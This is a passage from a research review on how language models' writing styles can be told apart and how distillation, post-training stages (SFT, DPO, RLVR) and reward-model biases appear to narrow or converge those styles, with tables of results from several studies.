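Accuracy also depends on the task. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish eight models from different families, then tested it on a separate set of prompts. Random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

| Task, from Modarres and colleagues | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Argument or advice | 95.3% |
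| Creative writing | 87.8% |
| Explanation | 84.7% |
| Combining supplied sources | 39.4% |
| Rewriting a supplied text | 35.9% |

Modarres and colleagues suggest that the last two tasks leave a model less freedom because the prompt supplies most of the content. Much of the accuracy on the other tasks may therefore come from differences in what the models write about. Some of the drop may also come from unfamiliar tasks, since the classifier was trained on other prompt collections, and each task had only 40 prompts. A rewriting task is still a useful check for a study of style because it holds most of the content constant.

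### When models learn from the same teacher

Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, can make models from different developers write alike. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5 to 59.8 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

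In the reverse experiment, they fine-tuned one copy of the Qwen2.5 7B base model on responses by the tuned Llama model and another copy on responses by the tuned Gemma model. A classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9 per cent of the time. In these experiments, the training examples had more influence on how recognizable a model was than the base model did. The fine-tuning used no reward model, so the style that many assistants share could come from shared teachers rather than from reward models.

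Student models pick up grammatical patterns as well as vocabulary from their teachers. In the controlled experiments of *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026), students tended to reproduce the part-of-speech sequences typical of their own teacher. The pattern remained after the researchers removed format markers copied from the training data.

These habits can be strong enough to identify the teacher. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, adapted a language model separately to each model family's writing. Their method assigns a text to the family whose adapted version best predicts the text's tokens. It identified the teacher of every distilled model they tested, even when students of the same teacher had different base models.

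A student can still be easy to tell from its teacher. Modarres and colleagues tested three student-teacher pairs and reached 75, 78 and 99.6 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. A student can be closer to its teacher than to any other model and still differ from it in a small, consistent way that a classifier can detect. If developers train several models on the same teacher, a good classifier may therefore continue to name each one correctly even as their styles converge.

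### Naming the lab without a list

All these classifiers choose from a fixed list of models whose text they were trained on. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) instead gave five recent language models a single text and asked which model wrote it, with no candidates, examples or web access. They call these models detectors, though the task here is to name the source rather than to separate machine text from human text.

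The texts came from 34 models released by 11 labs between September 2024 and October 2026. Each model was asked to write 25 short stories, 25 news articles and 25 opinion pieces. After a few refusals, there were 2,542 texts. The table shows how often each detector named the right lab.

| Detector, from Desai and colleagues | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Other eight labs | All texts |
|---|---|---|---|
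| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 59.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 44.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 22.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 11.1% |

The three best detectors almost never confuse OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with one another, so those labs' models clearly have not converged on a single style. But the detectors attribute too many texts to the big labs. Fable 5.2 is right only 51 per cent of the time when it attributes a text to Anthropic, and 39 per cent when it attributes one to OpenAI. Most of the texts it wrongly attributes to these two labs are by models from the other eight labs.

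The other eight labs' models may have distinctive styles despite the detectors' low accuracy on them. The detectors received no training examples, so they can recognize only styles they have already learned. For example, Fable 5.2 identified the exact model for 64 per cent of texts by the three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. A classifier trained on the newer models' outputs would probably do much better.

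### Distillation or a default answer

Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon made some of the same errors. Each attributed at least 89 per cent of texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. They attributed most texts by Grok 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and MiniMax M3 to GPT.

Desai and colleagues argue that these errors are consistent with distillation. They cite an advisory in which US agencies reported that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic also reported that Moonshot had collected Claude's outputs on a large scale between May and July 2026, and Kimi K3 came out in July. Anthropic described a similar campaign by Zhipu in June and July, shortly before GLM-5.3 came out in August. Anthropic competes with both labs, so it has a stake in these claims.

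The rival explanation is that a detector defaults to a familiar lab when it cannot identify a model. This happened when Opus 5.5 attributed 88 per cent of texts by the older Kimi K2 to Claude, although it detected few of Claude's typical traits in them. Desai and colleagues conclude that most of the open-weight models' texts that detectors attributed to Claude were errors of this kind.

They treat Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 as exceptions for two reasons. The first is that Fable 5.2 could recognize Moonshot's earlier style. It named the right lab for 93 per cent of texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77 per cent of those by Kimi K2.6, but for none by Kimi K3. This reason doesn't apply to GLM-5.3, because Fable 5.2 recognized few texts by any GLM model.

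The second reason comes from the detectors' explanations of their answers. All three noted the same dry wit in texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 as in Claude's own, and far less of it in texts by earlier Kimi and GLM models. Opus 5.5 and Argon attributed texts by both Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 to Claude, but found many more of Claude's traits in K3's. This makes it less likely that the detectors listed Claude's traits just to justify an answer they had already chosen.

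Desai and colleagues also checked the answers with a version of Burrows' Delta, which does not rely on a detector, using the 150 most common words and 16 features of punctuation, sentences and layout. They standardized each feature within each genre, averaged each model's scores over its texts and measured the distances between these averages.

The closer a model was to Claude relative to GPT on this measure, the more often the detectors attributed its texts to Claude (rank correlation 0.85). With one exception, the newest Kimi, GLM, Qwen and MiniMax models were 0.21 to 0.24 from the nearest Claude or GPT model, while the same labs' earlier models were at least 0.27 away. For comparison, two random halves of one model's texts were about 0.2 apart. Averages over half the texts are noisier than averages over all of them, which somewhat inflates that distance, so the newest models may be less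 close to Claude and GPT than this comparison suggests.

Another possibility is that all recent models share the dense prose that Clark and colleagues found hard to read. To test this, Desai and colleagues used regression to remove the part of each feature that six measures of dense writing could predict. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were still closest to a Claude model in every genre, but Kimi K3's shift towards Claude shrank to 48 per cent of its original size and GLM-5.3's to 71 per cent. The newer Qwen and MiniMax models' shift towards GPT kept its full size. Dense writing may therefore explain about half of Kimi K3's apparent shift towards Claude, but very little of the Qwen and MiniMax models' shift towards GPT.

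The check makes a simple fallback unlikely as the main explanation for the newest models, since their average style is close to Claude's or GPT's. It cannot show how the resemblance arose. Text by Claude is common on the web, so a lab could train on it without deliberately collecting it. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) warns that real training may involve several teachers and most leading models may already have learned from one another.

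Reported distillation does not always mislead detectors either. Anthropic reported that Alibaba had distilled Claude into Qwen3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, yet Fable 5.2 correctly named Alibaba for 89 per cent of texts by Qwen3.6 27B. Distillation for coding or other technical skills may leave a model's prose largely unchanged.

The Delta result is more useful for research on narrowing than the detectors' accuracy because it shows some labs' models moving closer to others. But it measures only average styles, so it does not show whether Kimi K3's texts vary less than those of earlier Kimi models.

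### What to report beside accuracy

The most important figures to add to a classifier's accuracy are the spread of styles within each model and the distance between models, measured on the same texts. Sun and colleagues report something close to this for their chat group. Average similarity on ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording, was 0.41 between responses by the same model and 0.26 between responses by different models. They give no such figures for the base group, so readers can't tell whether the classifier's lower accuracy there is because the models' average styles are closer together or because each model's style varies more.

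A study of post-training also needs a separate classifier for each stage. Ko and colleagues used the method of Sun and colleagues to train a classifier on older versions of five model families. The classifier was right 99.6 per cent of the time on new texts by those versions, but 72.0 per cent on texts by later versions, and 65.3 per cent when the subject area changed too. If a classifier trained on base models does badly on tuned ones, tuning may only have changed the features it relies on, and a new classifier could still tell the tuned models apart easily.

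The base and tuned classifiers need the same design and the same number of training texts, as well as matched prompts, settings and text lengths. With only 10 training texts, accuracy for the instruct group fell from 96.3 to 40.3 per cent. All responses to the same prompt should go into the same set, either training or test, so that the classifier cannot benefit from having already seen the topic.

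Accuracy becomes hard to read near 100 per cent. Under the assumptions of the first example, a rise from 99 to 99.9 per cent means that the gap between two models has grown from 4.7 to 6.2 standard deviations, a larger change than a rise from 50 to 70 per cent. Researchers can make such changes easier to see by giving the classifier shorter texts, or by reporting the estimated separation,

$$\frac{d}{\sigma}=2\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})$$

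for each pair of models. Results for individual pairs also reveal cases like Llama and Qwen, where one pair is responsible for most of the errors. If the classifier can meet models that are not on its list, it should be able to answer "none of these", and the study should report how often each answer is correct.

To find out how much of the accuracy comes from style, researchers can train one classifier on function words in full paragraphs, another on layout and a third on the complete text. They can then repeat the test on a rewriting task. A fourth classifier, trained to identify people who wrote on the same prompts, would show whether models are easier to tell apart than human authors.

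## Finding the training stage where style narrows

Comparing a base model with its final version measures the combined effect of all post-training stages. Suppose the within-model spread is 10 for the base model and 4 for the final version. SFT may have caused the whole drop, with preference tuning changing nothing. Or SFT may have raised the spread to 11 before preference tuning cut it to 4. The comparison gives the same result in both cases, so it cannot show whether preference tuning is responsible.

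Intermediate checkpoints show which training stage narrowed a model's style. Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 both have public checkpoints from after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR, so researchers can measure each one on the same prompts. These checkpoints also accept the same chat template and instructions, which avoids the mismatched inputs that complicate comparisons with a base model.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) had already compared training stages in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. According to Li and colleagues, they found that RLHF produced less diverse outputs than SFT. Researchers disagree about which stage matters most. Karouzos and colleagues cite work that attributes the loss of diversity in stories to DPO, in creative tasks to the reward step and in reasoning to SFT. They add that none of this work separated the effect of the training method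 from that of the training data.

### Three lineages of Olmo 3

To separate the two, Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. These were the base model and checkpoints from three lineages that start from it. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, while Instruct models answer directly. Both go through SFT, DPO and RLVR, but on different data. The six RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

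Each model gave 16 responses to every prompt in 15 tasks, which included summaries, mathematics, code, stories and contested questions. The researchers measured the average embedding distance between responses to the same prompt. The table shows how much this distance changed at each training stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share of base diversity kept |
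|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | | | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct end up with about the same diversity but lose it at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues link the difference to the SFT data. Think learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples generated by only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources. This explanation is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in content and format, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of teachers.

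Writing out reasoning does not explain the Think models' loss of diversity. Making these models skip their reasoning lowered accuracy on hard tasks but did not make their answers more diverse on most tasks. Stories were a partial exception, with embedding distance rising slightly, by 0.046.

The loss of diversity also varies widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning reduced Instruct's diversity by an amount equal to 37 per cent of the base model's. Some of the diversity lost in such tasks is variety in mistakes. Among correct answers alone, less than 10 per cent of the loss remained on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, while 83 per cent remained on IFEval, which tests precise instructions.

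The embedding mainly measures meaning, so these results are not direct evidence of stylistic collapse. As on the earlier creative-writing prompts, the researchers' count of distinct word sequences often held steady or rose after post-training, even as embedding distance fell. During Think's reinforcement learning, embedding distance instead rose slightly on most tasks, while the count of distinct word sequences fell on nearly all of them.

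To find the stage where style narrows, researchers need to apply stylistic measures to each checkpoint. Counts of distinct sequences do not measure style, because a model could use new words in every response and still keep the same proportions of pronouns, articles and participial clauses.

### Conventions that differ between models

Qiu and colleagues applied their 25 metrics to the checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B, using 263 of their chatbot prompts. They compared the two models with each other at each training stage, such as after SFT. They also measured how much each model's responses differed from one another.

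The responses of Olmo 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 became more similar in meaning. The embedding distance between them was 0.252 after SFT, 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR, so nearly all of the decrease happened at DPO. Shared wording also increased. But the embedding distance includes the variation within each model's responses. Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3 Instruct's responses became less varied at DPO, which would reduce its distance from Tülu 3 even if the two models' typical responses stayed equally far apart.

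Many differences in layout and phrasing between the two models became pronounced during SFT, and the later stages widened some and narrowed others. By the end of RLVR, the models differed more in whether they used headings and stock openings or closings, but less in how densely they used lists. The difference in vocabulary diversity grew at DPO and shrank at RLVR.

The function-word results would be the most useful for stylometry, but Qiu and colleagues present them only as a graph, without numbers for each stage. Their general summary, that grammatical distances narrowed during post-training, does not show how much function words contributed or which stage had the largest effect.

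Both models come from the Allen Institute for AI, so overlap in their training data could have contributed to the convergence. Comparing two models from unrelated developers would be a stronger test of whether DPO generally makes models more alike.

### Four checkpoints finish the same stories

The closest test of stylistic narrowing by stage comes from Li and colleagues, who had four checkpoints of Olmo with 32 billion parameters continue human short stories. The checkpoints were the base model and the Instruct versions after SFT, DPO and RLVR. The stories came from three sources:

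- *The New Yorker* supplied 3,023 professionally edited stories from 1945 to 2019.
- Tell Me a Story, a research collection, supplied 230 stories that 28 recruited writers had produced from prompts in workshops.
- StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish fiction, supplied 100 stories.

The researchers cut each story after 40, 60, 80 and 90 per cent of its sentences. Every checkpoint wrote five continuations from each cut at temperature 1.2. The researchers instructed the tuned checkpoints to keep the story's tone, style and voice and to aim for the length of the original ending. They gave the base model only the opening.

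To measure style, Li and colleagues computed a StyleDistance vector for every sentence and averaged the vectors within each continuation. They then measured how much these averages varied across stories and among the five continuations from the same cut. The variation among the five is a form of within-model spread. They measured distance from the human endings with the squared maximum mean discrepancy. The table gives the results for *The New Yorker*.

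| Checkpoint | Variance across stories (human = 1) | Variance among five continuations (base = 1) | Average distance among five continuations (base = 1) | Distance from human style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| SFT | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.14 | 0.41 |
| DPO | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| RLVR | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.52 |

The columns show narrowing at different stages. Across stories, about 94 per cent of the net fall in variance came at SFT. Among continuations of the same opening, variance fell by only 17 per cent at SFT and then by more than half at DPO. The average distance between those continuations rose at SFT. Variance gives more weight to extreme cases than average distance does, so it may have fallen at SFT because a few very unusual continuations produced by the base model were eliminated.

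The SFT result across stories depends on a comparison with unusual base model output. The base model's continuations of *New Yorker* stories averaged only 12 sentences, against 56 in the human endings, so its average for each story was noisier. When the researchers based every average on eight sentences, the base model's variance fell from 6.03 to 2.50 times the human level. Its sentences also averaged about 41 words, compared with 16 for the human writers, which suggests that some of its text was rambling or badly punctuated. Sampling at a temperature of 1.2 makes such text more likely.

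Other base models did not behave this way. Li and colleagues ran the same test on Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and on *New Yorker* stories their base versions had only 0.39 to 0.47 times the human variance. Much of the apparent collapse at SFT may therefore come from SFT removing a problem specific to Olmo's base model under these settings.

The fall at DPO is more convincing. The SFT and DPO checkpoints received the same instruction in a chat template. The DPO continuations were longer, at 43 sentences against 32, but the variance among the five continuations fell by 55 per cent, and the extra sentences would lower it by only about 25 per cent even if all of it were due to chance. When each average used eight sentences, the variance across stories still fell from 0.44 to 0.27 times the human level.

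### How the result changes with the instruction and the story

To test how much of the change at SFT came from the instruction, Li and colleagues also gave the base model the same instruction as plain text before the story. The table shows the variance of style across stories, with the human level set to 1. Li and colleagues recalculated the scale for each story source, so the figures are comparable only within a row and differ from those in the previous table.

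| Story source | Base, opening only | Base, with instruction | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 3.02 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Tell Me a Story | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| StoryStar | 0.95 | 1.01 | 1.45 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

The instruction alone reduced the base model's variance by 77 per cent on *New Yorker* stories, but made little difference for the other two sources. Anyone who compared only the first and third columns would attribute the prompt's large effect on the *New Yorker* stories to SFT.

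Compared with the base model given the instruction, the SFT checkpoint had 26 per cent less variance for both *The New Yorker* and Tell Me a Story but 44 per cent more for StoryStar. The SFT checkpoint also received a chat template, which Yun and colleagues found to reduce diversity, so these changes are not purely effects of training. DPO reduced variance by 35 per cent for *The New Yorker*, 12 per cent for Tell Me a Story and 79 per cent for StoryStar. The StoryStar figures are the least certain because they are based on only 100 stories.

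The effect of post-training on the model's distance from human style also depended on the source. Distance from the human endings doubled for *The New Yorker*, but fell from 0.088 to 0.018 for Tell Me a Story and stayed close to 0.02 for StoryStar. Someone who tested only StoryStar could conclude that post-training barely changed how close the model's prose was to human writing.

The final RLVR checkpoint also adapted its style very little to the source. The human endings differed in style by as much as 0.61 between sources, whereas the checkpoint's continuations differed by at most 0.01. Because the instruction asked for each story's style, this is evidence that the model has a narrow range even when asked for different styles. Li and colleagues do not report the same comparison for earlier checkpoints, so this comparison cannot show at which training stage the model lost that range.

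Some of the human difference could come from how the *New Yorker* texts were digitized, since a style embedding responds to punctuation and spacing. The base model's results also call for caution, because an emotion classifier labelled 47 per cent of the sentences in its *New Yorker* continuations as expressing conflict, but only 12 per cent for Tell Me a Story and 10 per cent for StoryStar. The researchers suggest that web data contain too much emotional writing, but that would not explain why the same model's output differed so much for the other two sources.

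### Simpler features, content and other models

The narrowing could partly be an artifact of the StyleDistance embedding. To check this, Li and colleagues measured seven simple features, including the rate of commas, the share of function words and average word length. Six of the seven varied less in the final model's continuations than in the human endings. Overall variance was 0.73 times the human level, a milder narrowing than in the style embedding (0.52). The check compares one model with many human authors and has no figures for the earlier checkpoints.

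Two further measures concern how content varies within a story. The researchers measured how far the topic shifted from each sentence to the next, then divided the standard deviation of these shifts by their mean. A low value means the topic shifts by similar amounts throughout the story.

| *New Yorker* continuations | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic jumps | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
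| Emotionally neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 35% | 43% | 45% |
| Sentences expressing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 26% | 14% | 13% |
| Sentences expressing conflict | 20% | 47% | 11% | 8% | 8% |

The steps became more even at both SFT and DPO. The instruction does not explain this, since adding it to the base model made them slightly less even. Emotion also changed at both stages, with most of the fall in conflict at SFT and the largest falls in surprise and curiosity at DPO. A reader who finds the final model's fiction flat may be responding to these changes as much as to its sentence style.

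The tests on other model families compared only a base version with an Instruct version. In all nine combinations of three families and three story sources, the Instruct model wrote fewer sentences expressing surprise, curiosity or conflict. Style variance, however, fell in only five combinations and rose in the other four, including all three for Llama. Gemma's style narrowed the most, with variance falling from 0.47 to 0.09 times the human level on *New Yorker* stories. Post-training therefore does not always narrow style on this measure, and Olmo's pattern may not apply to other families.

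### Where the three studies agree

| | Karouzos and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Olmo 3 7B, three lineages | Olmo 3 7B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B | Olmo 32B |
| Text | 15 tasks, from mathematics to stories | Answers to open-ended chatbot requests | Continuations of short stories |
| Responses per prompt | 16 | At least 30 | 5 |
| Temperature | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
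| Main evidence | Meaning, within a model | 25 metrics, mainly between models | Style embedding, within a model and across stories |
| SFT | Large fall in variety | Differences in layout and phrasing become pronounced | Depends on measure and source |
| DPO | Large fall for Instruct, small for Think | Meaning converges, habits change unevenly | Style variance falls for all three sources |
| RLVR | Small change on average | Small further convergence in meaning | Little change |

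The studies agree most about the stages after SFT in the Instruct models. Variety, or the distance between models, fell clearly after DPO and changed much less after RLVR. This holds for both meaning and the style embedding, at two model sizes and three temperatures.

The agreement among the three studies is weaker evidence than three independent replications would be, because two used the same Olmo 3 7B Instruct checkpoints and the third used a larger model from the same family. The evidence therefore mostly concerns one developer's training recipe. Only the study of stories gives figures for how similar in style one model's responses became at each stage, and it used a single embedding. Qiu and colleagues measured this similarity with many more features but show the results only as graphs.

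The studies' results for SFT are inconsistent. SFT removed much of the variety in meaning from the 7B models' outputs, but had a small and uncertain effect on the style of repeated continuations by the 32B model. The difference could come from the measure, the task or the temperature. A long story opening also fixes characters, setting and tone, which leaves the base model less freedom than a short question does.

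### Why the loss has no fixed division between stages

The effect of a training stage depends on the stages before it, so the table of Olmo 3 lineages doesn't show how much of the loss each stage caused on its own. For example, it doesn't establish that DPO caused about a third of Instruct's loss.

Suppose SFT alone reduces a model's spread from 100 to 50, DPO alone reduces it to 40, and both together reduce it to 35 in either order. If SFT comes first, DPO removes 15 of the 65 points lost, or 23 per cent. If DPO comes first, it removes 60 points, or 92 per cent. Both orders use the same two stages and end at the same spread, so neither percentage is DPO's true share.

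Something similar may have happened in Olmo 3. When DPO began, Think retained 38 per cent of the base model's diversity and Instruct retained 62 per cent. DPO then reduced these figures by 4 and 23 percentage points, respectively. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's smaller drop mainly to its lower starting diversity. They also found that DPO slightly increased Think's diversity on three mathematics and coding tasks.

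Instruct's SFT figure combines two opposite changes. Instruct's training began from Think's SFT checkpoint, which had already lost 62 points. The second round of SFT recovered 24 of them, leaving the net loss of 38 in the table. Instruct's SFT data therefore increased diversity in a model that had already narrowed, but these checkpoints don't show how the same data would have affected the base model.

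Each stage's share of the loss also depends on the scale. In percentage points, SFT accounts for 58 per cent of Instruct's total loss, DPO for 35 per cent and reinforcement learning for 8 per cent. If we instead measure each stage by the proportion of the remaining diversity it removed, using logarithms so that the stages add up, the shares are 44 per cent for SFT, 43 per cent for DPO and 13 per cent for reinforcement learning.

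The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the starting point. With the same method, average diversity rose by 4 points in the Think lineage and fell by 5 in the Instruct lineage. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that diversity in Think had already reached its lowest level and could only rise, whereas diversity in Instruct could still fall.

Researchers cannot separate these explanations using the existing checkpoints, because the Think and Instruct lineages differ in both their SFT checkpoints and their DPO data. They could test the explanations by training each SFT checkpoint separately on each lineage's DPO data, which would produce four models. If DPO's effect depended mainly on the starting checkpoint, both models trained from the Instruct checkpoint would lose more diversity than both trained from the Think checkpoint. If it depended mainly on the preference data, diversity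 would change by similar amounts in models trained on the same data.

The protocol for a base and tuned pair needs only a few additions to find the stage where style narrows. Researchers can run its three tuned conditions on the SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints, and add a condition that gives the base model the instruction as plain text. They should report Burrows' Delta and grammatical features for each checkpoint, with a confidence interval for the change between neighbouring stages on the same prompts. A significant fall between SFT and DPO would support the claim that DPO narrowed the style of that SFT model, but it would not show what share of the narrowing DPO causes in other training recipes.

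## Testing whether the reward model is the cause

A fall in variety between the SFT and DPO checkpoints shows when a model's style narrowed, but not why. To attribute the narrowing to the reward, a researcher has to show that the reward scores some styles higher than others and that this bias changed the model's writing. There is good evidence of the bias, but evidence that it caused the change is scarcer because the best way to get it is to alter the reward and train the model again.

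### How a small reward gap changes style

Preference tuning usually penalizes a model for its KL divergence from the original, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal tuned model π* weights each response by its original probability and an exponential of its reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

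This is the relation behind DPO, solved for the model instead of the reward. For two styles A and B that differ in nothing else, it becomes

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\; e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$$

Suppose a model uses styles A and B equally often, and the reward for A is 0.2 higher than the reward for B. If β is 0.1, the odds of A rise by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, and the model ends up using A 88 per cent of the time. If β is 0.05, it uses A 98 per cent of the time. If the two styles have equal rewards, their shares stay equal whatever β is.

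The table also includes a case where A starts out rare. The last two columns give the chance that two responses differ in style, a simple measure of within-model spread.

| Share of A before | Reward gap in favour of A | β | Share of A after | Two responses differ, before | Two responses differ, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | any | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 88% | 50% | 21% |
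| 50% | 0.2 | 0.05 | 98% | 50% | 4% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 45% | 18% | 50% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.05 | 86% | 18% | 24% |

In the last two rows, the reward favours the same styles as before but makes the model's style more varied. A reward narrows style if it favours what the model already does most, or if it favours a rare style so strongly that the others nearly disappear. To predict narrowing, a researcher therefore needs to know both what the reward favours and how often the model used each style to begin with.

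GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that reaching this target naturally reduces variety under common settings. One reason is that the target depends exponentially on reward. With β at 0.001, a reward gap of 0.01 between two responses multiplies their relative odds by about 22,000. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward less variety to the goal of maximizing average reward, and argues that the KL penalty only counteracts this pressure.

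GX-Chen and colleagues' other reason is that responses with equal rewards keep their original proportions. An automatic check gives every correct answer to a mathematics problem the same score, so if a model writes 90 per cent of its correct answers in one style before tuning, the ideal tuned model does the same. This explains why reinforcement learning fails to restore variety, but not why it would narrow the style of correct answers. It also fits the small stylistic changes that Li and colleagues found after RLVR.

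Training a model with a check for correct answers can change its style even if the check doesn't measure style. If answers in style A are right 80 per cent of the time and those in style B 40 per cent, a model that used both equally and then learned to give only correct answers would use A two thirds of the time.

The formula describes an ideal end point. Real training uses a limited number of steps and comparisons, so the formula predicts the direction of a change more reliably than its size.

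### A preference for typical text

Rewards may favour what a base model already does because annotators do. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that annotators prefer familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. Leaving out a noise term, they model the reward as

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. The ideal tuned model is then

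$$\pi^*(y \mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

Any positive α raises the base model's probabilities to a power above 1. With a power of 5, two equally useful responses that start at 60 and 40 per cent end at 88 and 12 per cent. Lowering the sampling temperature to 0.2 would have the same effect if it applied to whole responses instead of single tokens.

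Zhang, Yu and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. Responses to which a base model assigned higher probability tended to have higher helpfulness ratings. The estimate of α was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5, both clearly above zero.

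However, equally correct responses may not be equally useful. A well-organized answer could be both more likely and more helpful, and the estimate would count a preference for it as bias. The estimates also use likelihood per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole response, so 0.57 can't be substituted directly into the exponent.

Typicality bias amplifies what a base model already tends to write, so it does not easily explain habits the base model rarely shows, such as the overuse of participial clauses that Reinhart and colleagues found in the tuned Llama 3 models but not in their base versions. Sampling the base model at lower temperatures would be a simple test. If participial clauses became as common as in the tuned model, sharpening the base model's distribution could explain the change on its own.

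### Evidence that preferences include stylistic tastes

The best-documented biases of reward models concern formatting. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong et al., 2025) found that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models were all strongly biased towards lists, links, bold text and emojis.

Reward models may also favour the overall style of a particular language model. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five high-quality reward models and found biases of this kind, along with the familiar length bias. If several developers used similar reward models, their assistants could move towards one lab's style without training directly on its outputs.

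Changing the training data can reduce such biases. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned preference models on synthetic pairs of contrasting responses. They report that average miscalibration fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and a measure of skew towards the biased features from 20.5 to 10.0 per cent. Overall performance on RewardBench, a test of reward models, held steady.

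Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether people prefer the words that tuned models overuse. They first had the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. "Nuanced" increased the most, from 0.6 uses per million words in the base model's text to 51.4 in the Instruct model's.

They then had the Instruct model write hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts and discarded the versions that contained any of 21 well-known AI words, such as "realm". They chose 30 pairs of similar length from the rest, in which one version had many of the amplified words and the other had few. They recruited 400 participants from countries in the Global South, where AI companies often hire annotators. After they excluded careless responses, 4,039 ratings remained.

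Participants chose the version with more amplified words 52.4 per cent of the time. Even this small preference could have a large effect. It corresponds to a reward gap of 0.096 in the formula that turns reward gaps into preferences. With β at 0.1, a model that initially used both kinds of wording equally would end up using the favoured kind 72 per cent of the time.

But the preference itself is less certain than Juzek and Ward suggest. Their main test gives a p-value below 0.01, but it treats all ratings as independent even though each pair received about 135 of them. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between pairs and between participants, but they tested its average against zero instead of 50 per cent. The model's published figures imply a p-value of about 0.13 against 50 per cent.

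The result for "nuanced", the word that increased most, also counts against the explanation. Participants chose the version with more amplified words only 46.6 per cent of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5 per cent for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest the word may have stood out and put readers off.

Their comparison of a base model with an Instruct model also includes the effects of SFT. Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026) extend the approach to 42,000 abstracts and six model families in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*. They also compare only base and Instruct versions, so their "preference shift" could include words that became common during SFT.

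Public votes on chatbots also reflect people's tastes. On LMArena, users compare answers by two anonymous models, and the site turns their votes into Elo ratings like those in chess. Its style control adjusts the ratings for features such as length and formatting. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) used style control to examine Gemma 2 9B before and after further training with SimPO, a preference-tuning method similar to DPO.

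| Rating gain after SimPO, from Boughorbel and colleagues | Without style control | With style control |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | +20 | +15 |
| Creative writing | +33 | +26 |
| Coding | +19 | +6 |
| Mathematics | +10 | −12 |

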